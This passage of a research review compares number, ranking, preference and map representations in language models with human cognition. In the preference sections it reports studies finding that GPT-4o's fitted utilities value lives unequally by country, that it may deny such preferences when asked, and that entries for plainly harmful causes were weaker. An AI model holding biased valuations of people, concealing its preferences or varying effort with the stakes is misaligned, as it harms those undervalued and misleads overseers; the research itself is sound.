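| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | all odd numbers |
| 5 | 216° | 0° | 216° | 3, 8, 13, 18 … |
| 10 | 288° | 180° | 108° | 3, 13, 23, 33 … |
| 100 | 28.8° | 18° | 46.8° | 13, 113, 213 … |

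The only number below 100 that fits all four rows is 13. In principle the last row is enough, but neighbouring numbers are so close on that circle that a small error would change the answer. If noise moved the angle from 46.8 to 52 degrees, the nearest number would be 14. The circle with period 10 corrects this error by limiting the answer to numbers ending in 3, so the large circle only has to be accurate enough to distinguish 13 from 3 and 23.

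In a network, each circle takes up two coordinates, the cosine and sine of the angle. Adding angles then requires multiplying coordinates, as in the formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

### The number helix

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found this code in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, three language models with six to eight billion parameters. They began by running GPT-J on every whole number from 0 to 360 and recording the activations after the first layer. They then applied a Fourier transform, which breaks a pattern into repeating waves, and waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For numbers up to 99, the activations' position along the direction in which they varied most also rose almost steadily with the number, as on a number line.

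A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spring. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore described the activation for a number *a* with nine quantities: *a* itself, and the cosine and sine of 2π*a*/*T* for each of the periods *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They chose 100 partly because it was prominent in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

To test whether the models use the helix, the researchers gave GPT-J a problem such as 40 + 5, replaced the activation at 40 with one for 8, and measured how much the model's score for 13, the answer to 8 + 5, rose. Inserting the real activation for 8 raised the score for the new answer by 8.34 on average. Inserting only what the nine-part helix captures raised it by 7.21, compared with 6.13 for the nine directions of greatest variation and 3.09 for a smooth curve with nine terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random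 order had no such effect. Deleting the helix from the activations damaged addition roughly as much as deleting the activations altogether.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention steps, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for the two numbers to the end of the problem. Feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They could not isolate how the feed-forward steps combine the two helices. They suspect the cosine formula, but acknowledge that a model may use several methods at once. The helix was also an incomplete description for other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5 and division by 5, where it restored less of the right answer than the directions of greatest variation did.

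The evidence that these models use the helix, at least to add small numbers, is among the strongest for any structure in interpretability. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B also uses the same addition machinery to answer calendar questions.

### Why different models share the code

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports periods of 2, 5 and 10 in models from several companies, in networks that are not transformers and in static word embeddings. The same periods appear even in a count of how often each number occurs in text. Writers favour round numbers, so the counts rise and fall in steps of ten.

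A periodic pattern can therefore be present without being of much use. Fu and colleagues tested this by training probes to read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from its initial vector. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer with 300 million parameters. They scored close to 0 on an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's period-10 wave was stronger.

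A toy code shows how this can happen. Suppose a network represents each number below 100 by one value, the last digit plus *B* times the tens digit. If *B* is 0.01, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 get the values 3.00, 3.01 and 3.02, and a probe can easily separate them from numbers ending in 4. If *B* is 7, they get 3, 10 and 17, and are mixed in with numbers that have other endings. In both codes, the average value for numbers ending in 4 is exactly 1 higher than for those ending in 3, so the wave with period 10 is equally strong, but a simple probe can find the last digit only in the first code.

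Static word embeddings trained on the same text scored 27 and 29. The transformer thus passes the test of presence by a wide margin, because of how numbers occur in context. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping common numbers common, the waves remained but the probe's score fell to chance. The score dropped to 29 when they kept the sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated passages.

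The periods come from the way people write numbers. Fu and colleagues trained small models from scratch on addition in other bases. Probes could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, which has only one prime factor, the waves had arbitrary periods and the probes failed. Language models share a notation and learn from similar text, so the similarity of their number codes is weak evidence that all intelligent systems represent numbers this way.

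### Distance and size effects in models

A model does the same amount of computation whether it compares 1 with 2 or 1 with 9, so it has no reaction time to measure. Researchers instead usually measure how similar its activations for two numbers are, and assume that numbers with more similar activations would be harder to compare. In an early 2023 study, Shah and colleagues found distance and size effects in the vectors that models look up for numbers before taking context into account.

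Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *The Representational Geometry of Number*, extended the test to numbers in sentences. They used two older models, BERT and GPT-2, and two newer ones, Qwen2.5 and Qwen2.5-Math, a version with extra mathematical training. The sentences presented the numbers 1 to 9 as quantities, in comparisons, in sums, in sequences and as odd or prime numbers. They recorded the activation at the number, about three-quarters of the way through each model's layers.

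The distance effect and the effect of the ratio between two numbers both fitted the results almost perfectly in BERT and Qwen2.5-Math, the two models reported in detail. The size effect was less consistent. BERT showed it in every task, while Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences about larger numbers and the next number, but not in those about smaller numbers and the previous number.

The numbers kept much the same arrangement from task to task, even though each task used largely different directions in activation space. Hu and colleagues measured this by shifting, rotating and rescaling the arrangement from one task to fit that from another. The average mismatch was about 0.01, compared with at least 0.077 when they shuffled the numbers. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separated odd from even numbers was almost at right angles (88.8 degrees) to the direction for size, so the model can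 represent one property without disturbing the other.

These results show only that the representation is present, not that the model uses it, because Hu and colleagues did not intervene on the activations. Some of the sentences also reveal which numbers are neighbours. "The number after two is three", for example, mentions a neighbour of the number under study, and attention can carry information from one to the other.

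Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, ran a broader test and preregistered the main predictions. Cacioli measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and later in Qwen2.5-7B. Logarithmic spacing fitted better than even spacing in every layer of the second half of each model. In Llama's best layers, the measured distances correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with logarithmic distances and at 0.51 to 0.69 with linear distances.

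Cacioli also tested behaviour, with questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is the larger quantity. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger number was 5% greater to 89% when it was three times as great. Psychologists summarise such results as a Weber fraction, the relative difference someone needs to tell two quantities apart. People need about 10 to 25% for numbers. Llama needed about 20% and Qwen about 18%, though both estimates are very uncertain. Mistral needed 53%, and its accuracy depended more on the absolute difference than on the ratio. Mistral had the same logarithmic spacing as Llama, so the spacing does not guarantee human-like judgements.

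Moving Llama's activations along the direction for size in an early layer changed its choices by about 2.8 percentage points, roughly four times as much as moving them in random directions. In a later layer, where the logarithmic spacing was clearest, the direction for size had barely more effect than a random one. The model may use the later activations in some way that moving them in a straight line does not reveal. But a researcher who assumed that the model relied on the clearest number line would probably have picked the wrong layer.

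Cacioli found no sign that circles were needed to explain the distances, which seems to contradict Kantamneni and Tegmark. The choice of numbers probably explains the difference. Apart from 15, all of Cacioli's numbers above 10 were multiples of ten, which fall at the same point on each of the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10. Hu and colleagues used only the numbers 1 to 9, which do not complete a turn of the circle with period 10. So studies designed to find a line have tended to use numbers that make the circles hard to detect.

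### Where the number line fits and where it fails

Language models, like people, represent numbers in order, with neighbours close together and less room for larger numbers. But many other systems do the same. *Computer Vision Modeling of the Development of Geometric and Numerical Concepts* reports distance, size and ratio effects in networks trained on images. One explanation, which Cacioli favours, is that small numbers are much more common than large ones, so any system with limited precision does best to use most of it for small numbers. Cacioli found that frequency falls steeply with size in six million whole numbers from web text. If this is the reason, people and models resemble each other because both encounter small numbers more often, and we can learn little else from the resemblance about how a model works.

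The errors of language models are a harder test of the analogy, and many of them come from digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999. The logarithmic distance between the numbers explained about 61% of the variation in the ratings. The number of digit changes needed to turn one number into the other explained about 21%, and the two measures together explained 73%.

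Shared digits can lead models to make bad decisions. In one test scenario, a model needs a compound at 785 parts per million and must choose the closer of two test tubes, at 685 and 791. The correct choice is 791, but 685 shares two digits with 785. In problems like this one, Llama-3.1-8B chose the wrong tube 37% of the time with three-digit numbers and 47% of the time with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o almost never did. The mental number line predicts confusion between 785 and 791 instead, because they are close together on it. A safety team that relied on this analogy would test for that confusion and could miss the more dangerous one between 785 and 685.

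Decimal notation affects both language models and people, so the contrast between them is not absolute. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found that activations in six models change more between 9 and 10, and between 99 and 100, than logarithmic distance predicts. There was little or no such jump at 15 or 150. People's reaction times also jump when a comparison crosses from one decade into the next. People also find it easier to compare 42 with 57 than 47 with 62, although both pairs are 15 apart, because in the second pair the smaller number has the larger last digit. Psychologists take this as evidence that people process tens and units separately.

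The mental number line has nothing that corresponds to a circle on which 3, 13 and 23 coincide. The closest human counterpart to the circles is written arithmetic. Kantamneni and Tegmark make this comparison, suggesting that models add with circles because the result is more accurate, just as people add with digits rather than a slide rule.

A model can also encode a good number line but fail to use it when answering. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. Probes on seven models with seven or eight billion parameters picked the larger number more than 90% of the time. When the same models answered in words, they were right only 50 to 70% of the time. GPT-4.1 answered 94% correctly and did worst when the numbers were close. That looks like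 a distance effect, but any imprecise comparison would produce the same pattern.

Psychology has mainly contributed methods here. Similarity ratings, which psychologists developed to study people, revealed the confusion over digits, and Weber fractions showed that similar spacing can go with different behaviour. The number line led researchers to look for logarithmic spacing, but not to the helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the idea of adding on a circle from earlier studies of tiny networks trained on clock-style arithmetic.

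### Training a model on the helix

If models need to represent numbers on circles to add, training them to do so should help them learn addition. Hong, Ma and Zhao (2026) tried this in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* by adding a penalty to the training of small language models. The penalty contains no answers to sums, and it grows as the arrangement of the model's activations for numbers diverges from the arrangement of those numbers on a helix.

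In the main experiment, Hong and colleagues trained a model with 53 million parameters on ordinary web text in which 2% of the tokens belonged to addition problems, and applied the penalty from 5% to 40% of the way through training. Accuracy on new sums, averaged over the whole of training, was 70% with the penalty and 18% without it. A helix with the numbers in shuffled positions did not improve accuracy, so the benefit came from putting each number in the right place. With four times as much training text, the advantage shrank to 85% with the penalty against 69% without it, because the ordinary model had more time to learn.

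The helix suits addition and subtraction but not multiplication, because adding or subtracting a number turns every circle by a fixed angle and multiplying does not. Hong and colleagues took partly trained versions of a larger model, OLMo-2-7B, and trained them on all three operations together. The helix improved addition and subtraction by 12 to 21 percentage points and made multiplication 11 to 12 points worse. They also tried a logarithmic arrangement, which turns multiplication into addition and is the spacing that psychologists propose for the mental number line, but it did not help with multiplication either.

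Tidying up the helix after training did not help either. But replacing a number's position on the helix with another number's ruined the model's sums, which is further evidence that models use the code. These experiments involved simple arithmetic, and the models trained from scratch had at most about a billion parameters.

The models in the main experiment read every number up to 999 as a single token, so they had to learn that 47 is four tens and seven units. When Hong and colleagues split numbers into separate digits instead, the model learned about as fast as with the best version of the helix, and adding the helix as well made little difference. This suggests that the helix helps by supplying the place value that single-token numbers leave out.

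## Rankings built from pairwise comparisons

People learn the order of numbers by counting, but they work out many other rankings from pairwise comparisons, such as which team beat which. Psychologists study this ability with a task called transitive inference. The experimenter invents a ranking of, say, seven unfamiliar pictures, A to G, and teaches participants only the neighbouring pairs (A beats B, B beats C, and so on). The participants then judge pairs they have never practised.

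Choosing between A and G is an easy test, because A always won during training and G always lost. Pairs such as B and D are more informative, because each picture won against one neighbour and lost to the other, so someone who remembered only how often each had won would have to guess. People usually choose B. Pigeons, rats and monkeys do too, according to studies cited in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks* (Russin, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

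### A mental line or a set of learned values

In most experiments, people compare two items in a ranking more accurately, and often faster, when the items are further apart, as they do with numbers. Someone who reasoned from "B beats C" and "C beats D" to "B beats D" should find distant pairs harder, because they need more steps and any step can go wrong. Many psychologists therefore infer that here too people build a mental line as they learn, which lets them compare any two items in one step.

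The rival explanation is that the learner simply assigns each item a value. After each mistake, the learner raises the winner's value a little and lowers the loser's. A's value rises because A always wins. B loses to A, but once A's value is high, the learner expects that loss and lowers B's value only slightly, while B's wins over C raise it. Eventually the values decrease steadily from A to G, although the learner has never thought of the seven items as a series.

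Samuel Lippl and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, worked out when simple learners will generalise in this way. A learner that only subtracts one item's value from another's always does, because if B's value is above C's and C's is above D's, B's is above D's. Lippl and colleagues showed that a learner that can also memorise each pair separately still generalises if its training favours small weights, as many standard training methods do.

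A toy example with four items shows why. The score for each trained pair is the difference between the two items' values plus a bonus memorised for that pair, and it must equal 1. The learner picks the values and bonuses whose squares have the smallest sum. This gives A, B, C and D the values 0.57, 0.14, −0.14 and −0.57.

| Pair | Difference in value | Memorised bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (trained) | 0.43 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
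| B over C (trained) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| A over C (new) | 0.71 | none | 0.71 |
| B over D (new) | 0.71 | none | 0.71 |
| A over D (new) | 1.14 | none | 1.14 |

The learner gets every new pair right and is most confident about the most distant one. Item values are efficient because B's value helps with two trained pairs, while a bonus helps with only one. The trained pairs also score higher than new pairs two steps apart, and some studies have found the same advantage in people. So neither transitive inference nor the distance effect proves that a learner has anything more elaborate than a number for each item. However, Lippl and colleagues found that networks generalised poorly on this task when they heavily reshaped their internal representations during training, even though such reshaping helps with many other tasks.

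### Joining two orders

Separate values for each object are a weaker explanation of how people combine rankings. In *Neural knowledge assembly in humans and neural networks*, Stephanie Nelli and colleagues (2023) taught people the order of two separate sets of objects, then briefly taught them that the lowest object in one set ranked just above the highest in the other. A learner that adjusted only the values of those two objects would get that pair right but misjudge many other pairs, because the remaining objects would keep their old values.

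Many participants nevertheless began to treat all the objects as one long series. Brain scans showed a matching change in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex. Before the two sets were linked, objects with the same rank in each set produced similar activity, as if the sets were two lines lying side by side. Afterwards, the activity resembled two lines laid end to end. An ordinary neural network did not reorganise as quickly. To reproduce the effect, Nelli and colleagues changed its learning rule so that changing the representation of one object also shifted those of other objects whose relative positions the network had already learned well.

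*An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes another solution. Researchers trained its networks to learn new orders, and these networks also show the distance effect and can link lists. While processing one pair, they bring earlier items back into working memory and keep learning about them. In both cases, fast reorganisation required more than adjusting the two items on display.

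### Orders in the weights and orders in the prompt

A language model can store a ranking in its weights, as it does with the populations of countries, or read a new one in its prompt. Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, compared the two in small transformers. When the order of seven images stayed fixed during training, the transformer learned it from neighbouring pairs and generalised to the other pairs, with higher accuracy when the images were further apart in the order. Its final activations varied most along a direction that arranged the pairs by the signed distance between their images in the order.

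When every prompt contained a new order, the transformer learned to find the matching pair in the prompt and copy the answer. It was perfect on neighbouring pairs but could only guess at new pairs, except those that included the top or bottom item. It did better after training on distant pairs, or after first training on a task that involved fitting straight lines. So a transformer's tendency to build a line depends on how it learns.

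Russin and colleagues tested the same contrast in people and in large language models. They propose that both can read a familiar order off a stored line, but work through a new one step by step. If so, items far apart in the order should be easier to compare when they are familiar and harder when they are new.

Forty people learned the order of seven items, then were tested on those items and on new ones, for which the relations between neighbours were displayed. On the familiar items, their accuracy rose with the distance between the items in a pair. On the new items, they became less accurate and slower as distance increased. Language models answered questions about familiar rankings, such as countries by population, and invented ones, such as the heights of named people. Of 18 models, 15 showed the same reversal in accuracy. When models could reason in writing, 18 of 19 wrote more for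 more distant pairs in the invented rankings.

Russin and colleagues also intervened on Qwen3-32B, an open model. Erasing the direction in its activations that encoded the ranking of US states by population made its immediate answers about that ranking less accurate, but did not impair its answers when it first reasoned in writing from relations given in the prompt. Disabling 32 attention components that read those relations impaired the reasoned answers but not the immediate ones. The stored ranking therefore passes the test of use, but the test of presence is less clear because researchers have also found rankings, such as animals by size, in static word embeddings.

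Psychologists had long proposed that people have an intuitive and an analytic route to transitive inference. A precise version of that proposal predicted where the models would make mistakes, so the analogy between people and models does well on prediction. For example, when the prompt gave an order that reversed the real one, models answering immediately were less accurate than when it matched, in 81 of 110 combinations of model and topic. Written reasoning improved accuracy on the reversed orders in 98 of the 110. An agent that answers immediately may therefore follow a ranking from its training instead of one that its operator has just supplied.

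### Preferences and cycles

Rankings of outcomes matter most for safety, because a model that consistently preferred bad outcomes might act to bring them about. Preferences are transitive if a chooser who prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* also prefers *x* to *z*. A utility scale gives each outcome *x* a number *U*(*x*), so that *U*(*x*) is greater than *U*(*y*) exactly when the chooser prefers *x* to *y*.

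Suppose an AI travel assistant prefers the train to the coach, the coach to the plane, and the plane to the train. A utility scale for these preferences would need

*U*(train) > *U*(coach) > *U*(plane) > *U*(train),

which would make the train's number greater than itself. No set of numbers can do this, however cleverly one chooses them. The assistant could also lose money. If it paid a euro for each swap to an option it preferred, it would be back with its original ticket after three swaps and have three euros less.

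Amos Tversky showed in 1969 that some people have preferences that form a cycle. He offered a series of gambles, from a 7 in 24 chance of winning $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of winning $4.00. Each gamble had a 1 in 24 better chance of winning than the one before, but a prize 25 cents smaller. He drew the chances as slices of a circle, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay out. Some people chose the larger prize between neighbouring gambles, but the better odds between the first and last. They therefore preferred each gamble to the next, but the last to the first.

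In transitive inference, by contrast, one value per item guarantees a consistent order. Tversky's participants seem to have compared the gambles feature by feature and ignored small differences, so the features that decided their choice varied from pair to pair. But Tversky had selected the participants who seemed most likely to show the effect. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) summarises later research as finding that people's violations cluster among options of nearly equal value, and that gross violations are rare once researchers allow for random variation in choices. Human preferences are thus mostly transitive, but they are a lenient standard for language models because they allow lapses between close options.

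### Fitting a utility scale to a model

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' preferences fit a utility scale. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak", a 10% fall in global poverty and a devastating asteroid impact. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and required the answer "A" or "B". They typically repeated each question ten times, and presented each pair in both orders.

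They then fitted a model that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who in the 1920s used paired comparisons to measure people's attitudes. It gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μ*x* − μ*y*) / √(σ²*x* + σ²*y*)),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the first about 84% of the time.

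Mazeika and colleagues sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of such sets, but the rate in the largest models was below 1%. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

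They also trained linear probes to predict each outcome's utility from the model's activations. In larger models, the probes predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. This is evidence that the activations contain information about preferences, but a successful probe may rely on something simpler. For example, a fall in poverty sounds more pleasant than an asteroid strike, so a probe that detected only the tone of a description would do well on many pairs. A comparison with static word embeddings would help to rule this out. The probes also don't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

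The most alarming results concerned human lives. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get this figure they fitted a curve to each country,

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people saved, and found the numbers at which two countries had equal utility. If *a* is the same for both, the exchange rate is *e* raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. A model that barely responds to the number of lives has a small *a*, so even a slight leaning produces a dramatic rate. Suppose that *a* is 0.1, the gap is 0.23 and each variance is 0.5. The exchange rate is then ten to one, although with equal numbers of lives the model would favour the preferred country only 59% of the time. These are invented figures, but they show why an exchange rate says little without the choices behind it.

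### Wording, option order and neutral answers

Critics object that the forced choice may create the preferences it appears to measure. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) describes a test of GPT-4o with the same countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, but when the scale had a neutral midpoint, it chose "No preference" for every pair. The ranking of countries therefore depends on the form of the question. The model may still have a leaning, since a model trained to treat all lives as equal might choose the neutral answer in any case. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that GPT-4o may deny such preferences when asked directly.

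The order of the options is a second problem. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), which studies choices between hotel rooms, Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option. Llama 3.3 70B had a weaker order bias, and GPT-4o had little or none.

Mazeika and colleagues reply that a model may pick "A" in both orders because it is indifferent and has to answer something. GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but it chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000, in either order. Averaging the two orders turns "always A" into a 50–50 choice, and across many models this made the fitted utilities better at predicting held-out choices. The reply is persuasive for cases like the car, where changing the stakes reveals a consistent preference, but not for a model that picks the first option whatever the stakes.

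They also tested whether wording mattered by using seven languages, different phrasings, typing errors, other labels for the options and long software logs placed before the question. In GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. But when a list includes items as different as kayaks and asteroids, its overall order can stay nearly the same while close neighbours swap places. The contested comparisons, between equal numbers of lives in different countries, are the kind most likely to reverse. The models were also judging which state of the world is better, and a model could do that consistently without being willing to sacrifice one group for the other.

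### Testing the scale on new choices

Fitting a scale to a fixed set of choices is a weak test of whether a model has coherent values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test in *Incoherent Values?*. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable, by varying one feature. After checks, they kept 100 of these sets. They compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. If a model has coherent values and prefers the fifth version to the fourth, it should choose the fifth over any given outcome at least as often as it chooses the fourth over that outcome.

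When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time on average. When they compared each version with the unrelated outcomes instead, only about 60% of the ladders had results that never fell from the worst version to the best. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning did best, at 80%. Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scored 41% and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 54%. With reasoning, they scored 59% and 74%.

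The measure is strict because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. The closest curve without a dip still explained 93% of the variation on average, so the models did respond to the improvements. The failures are compatible with the low rate of cycles in *Utility Engineering*, since most sets of three from a varied list contain outcomes that are far apart in value. The ladders test fine differences, and people also tend to be inconsistent when options are close. Tversky's explanation may also apply. Comparing two versions of the same outcome directly makes the one feature that differs obvious, but comparing each with an unrelated outcome draws attention to other features.

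Even a consistent order would not ensure that the gaps between the numbers measure how much better one option is than another. Stevens's distinction between order and spacing matters here because an assistant needs both to weigh price against quality. Ford and colleagues tested this with flights, apartments and hotels. They asked six models how much a user with stated preferences would pay for each option and, separately, what change in price would make the user indifferent between two options. If the user would pay up to $300 for one flight and $250 for another, and both cost $200, the user should be indifferent if the second became $50 cheaper. The two kinds of answer disagreed persistently, and averaging repeated answers did not remove the disagreement, so no single dollar scale could account for both.

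Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether fitted utilities affect the work models produce. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted 94% of new choices between outcomes. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition, in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake compared entries written for a high-ranked outcome with entries for a low-ranked one.

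Entries written for outcomes the model preferred won 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models had room to improve, because urging them to make an effort produced the better entry 77% of the time. The stakes could also affect quality, since entries written for a plainly harmful cause won only 41% of the time against entries with no cause attached. Zhou and Ackerman cite a related study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. For safety teams, the fitted utilities may therefore predict what a model will recommend or refuse better than how hard it will work for an outcome.

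## Maps and timelines decoded from language models

A map needs two dimensions, one more than a ranking or a utility scale. Researchers have used probes to read rough world maps and historical timelines from language models, and some took these results as a sign that the systems contain a model of the world. Much of the same information is available from a simple record of which words appear near each other.

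### How people misremember geography

Reno, Nevada, lies west of San Diego, California, but most people believe it lies to the east. Albert Stevens and Patty Coupe (1978), in *Distortions in judged spatial relations*, found errors like this when they asked people to judge the direction from one city to another. They proposed that people store the relative position of two places only if both belong to the same larger unit, such as a state, and otherwise work out the direction from the positions of the larger units. Nevada is mostly east of California, so people conclude that Reno is east of San Diego.

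In her review of such errors, *Distortions in Cognitive Maps*, Barbara Tversky (1992) adds that most people put Portland, Maine, north of Portland, Oregon, although it is well to the south. Maine, unlike Oregon, borders Canada. Stevens and Coupe found the same kind of error with invented maps that people had just learned.

Borders also affect how quickly people answer. In a 1981 experiment on cities in North Dakota and Minnesota, people took longer to decide which of two cities in the same state was further east when the cities were close together, much as they take longer to compare numbers that are close in value. When the cities were in different states, people answered quickly whatever the distance.

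Other errors could not come from any single map. Students judged the distance from an ordinary campus building to a landmark to be shorter than the distance from the landmark to the building, although distance on a map is the same in both directions. Tversky concluded that people do not seem to have one coherent map of a place. Some errors are also hard to avoid. In *Distortions in memory for maps* (Tversky, 1981), people tended to line up places with north–south and east–west axes even after a warning.

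Some distortions may come from language. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, tested this with static word embeddings. They gave each city a "linguistic latitude",

cos(city, North) − cos(city, South),

where the cosine measures how similar two words' vectors are. A city scores high if its name appears in contexts more like those of "North" than those of "South". Across 25 European capitals and eight languages, real latitude explained 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude. For longitude, the figure was 10%.

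Forty-three Italian students then judged which of two Italian cities was further north. The gap in real latitude better predicted the students' accuracy, but the gap in linguistic latitude better predicted their speed. The same pattern appeared when 41 students saw a dot on a map of Italy and chose which of two cities it marked.

Gatti and colleagues' evidence is too thin to establish their conclusion that language accounts for the distortions in people's judgements. Linguistic latitude explained about 7% of the variation in response times in the first task, compared with 5% for real latitude, and its advantage in the second task only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiments did not test for particular errors like the one about Reno. Influence could also run the other way, with people's distorted ideas of geography shaping the text used to build the embeddings.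 Gatti and colleagues expect language to matter less for places that people learn about from journeys rather than from text.

### Places and dates in Llama 2

The best-known maps decoded from a language model come from *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark. They gave Llama 2 models the names of nearly 40,000 places and more than 37,000 historical figures, and recorded the activation at the last token of each name. They then trained linear probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude or a person's year of death, and tested the probes on held-out names. They ran similar tests on American places, artworks and news headlines.

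Gurnee and Tegmark scored the probes with R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, a probe that always predicts the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for years of death, with the highest scores in the largest model. More flexible, nonlinear probes did little better. They also found individual neurons that tracked place or time.

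They had asked whether language models learn only "superficial statistics" or more coherent representations of the real world. They found evidence for the latter, which they described as "the basic ingredients of a world model". Similar findings have followed. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the vectors of early texts from those of late ones, and found that other texts fell in roughly chronological order along the resulting direction.

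Earlier studies had already given reasons for caution. In 2009 Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word statistics. Louwerse and Nick Benesh later did the same for Middle-earth, using *The Lord of the Rings*. In 2021 Bastien Liétard and colleagues found that three early language models predicted city coordinates no better than Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings. Gurnee and Tegmark objected that this study had used small models and only a few hundred cities, but they did not test static embeddings on their own much larger dataset.

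### The same probes on static embeddings

Barenholtz (2026) ran that comparison in *World Properties without World Models* by replacing the activations with static embeddings. Barenholtz kept Gurnee and Tegmark's type of probe, their places and historical figures, and their split into training and test items. Each name's vector was the average of the vectors for its words.

An average of word vectors is the same for Portland, Maine, and Portland, Oregon, if the name is just "Portland". Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. The table compares results on the places and people that have one.

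| Source of the vectors | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death | Median error for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia-2.8B, a small language model | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
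| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Even the averaged word vectors explain about half of the variation. The article vectors come close to Llama 2 on years of death and match Pythia's R² on places. This comparison favours the article vectors because each is already matched to the right place or person, and because they come from Wikipedia, which was also the source of the dataset. Still, they show that word associations alone can produce most of a probe's success once it is clear which place or person the name refers to.

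Barenholtz also looked for words whose vectors were more similar to the names of places in one part of the world than another. The names of places further east were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and those of places further west were closer to the names of American universities. "Dengue" and "Madagascar" were closer to the names of places further south. A probe can combine many such similarities to estimate a place's coordinates, even though no single word specifies them.

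Llama 2 still had an advantage on places, with a median error less than a third of that of the article vectors. This advantage did not come simply from combining the words in a name, because averaging the vectors Llama 2 looks up for a name's tokens before any processing did little better than GloVe. So the model passes the test of presence for places, though by a smaller margin than the original scores suggested. For years of death, its lead over the article vectors was too small to be reliable.

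### Sorting by country and century

A high R² can hide how little a probe knows about a map's details. Suppose that one country has towns at 9, 10 and 11 degrees north and another has towns at 49, 50 and 51. A predictor that always answers 10 for the first country and 50 for the second is wrong by one degree for four towns and exactly right for the other two. Its squared errors add up to 4, compared with 2,404 for a predictor that always answers the overall average of 30. Its R² is therefore

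1 − 4/2404 = 0.998,

although it cannot tell which of two towns in the same country is further north.

In the real dataset too, Barenholtz found that a predictor that knows only each place's country, and answers with that country's average position, scores 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Knowing only the century of each historical figure gives a score that rounds to 1.00. Most of Llama 2's advantage over the static embeddings came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

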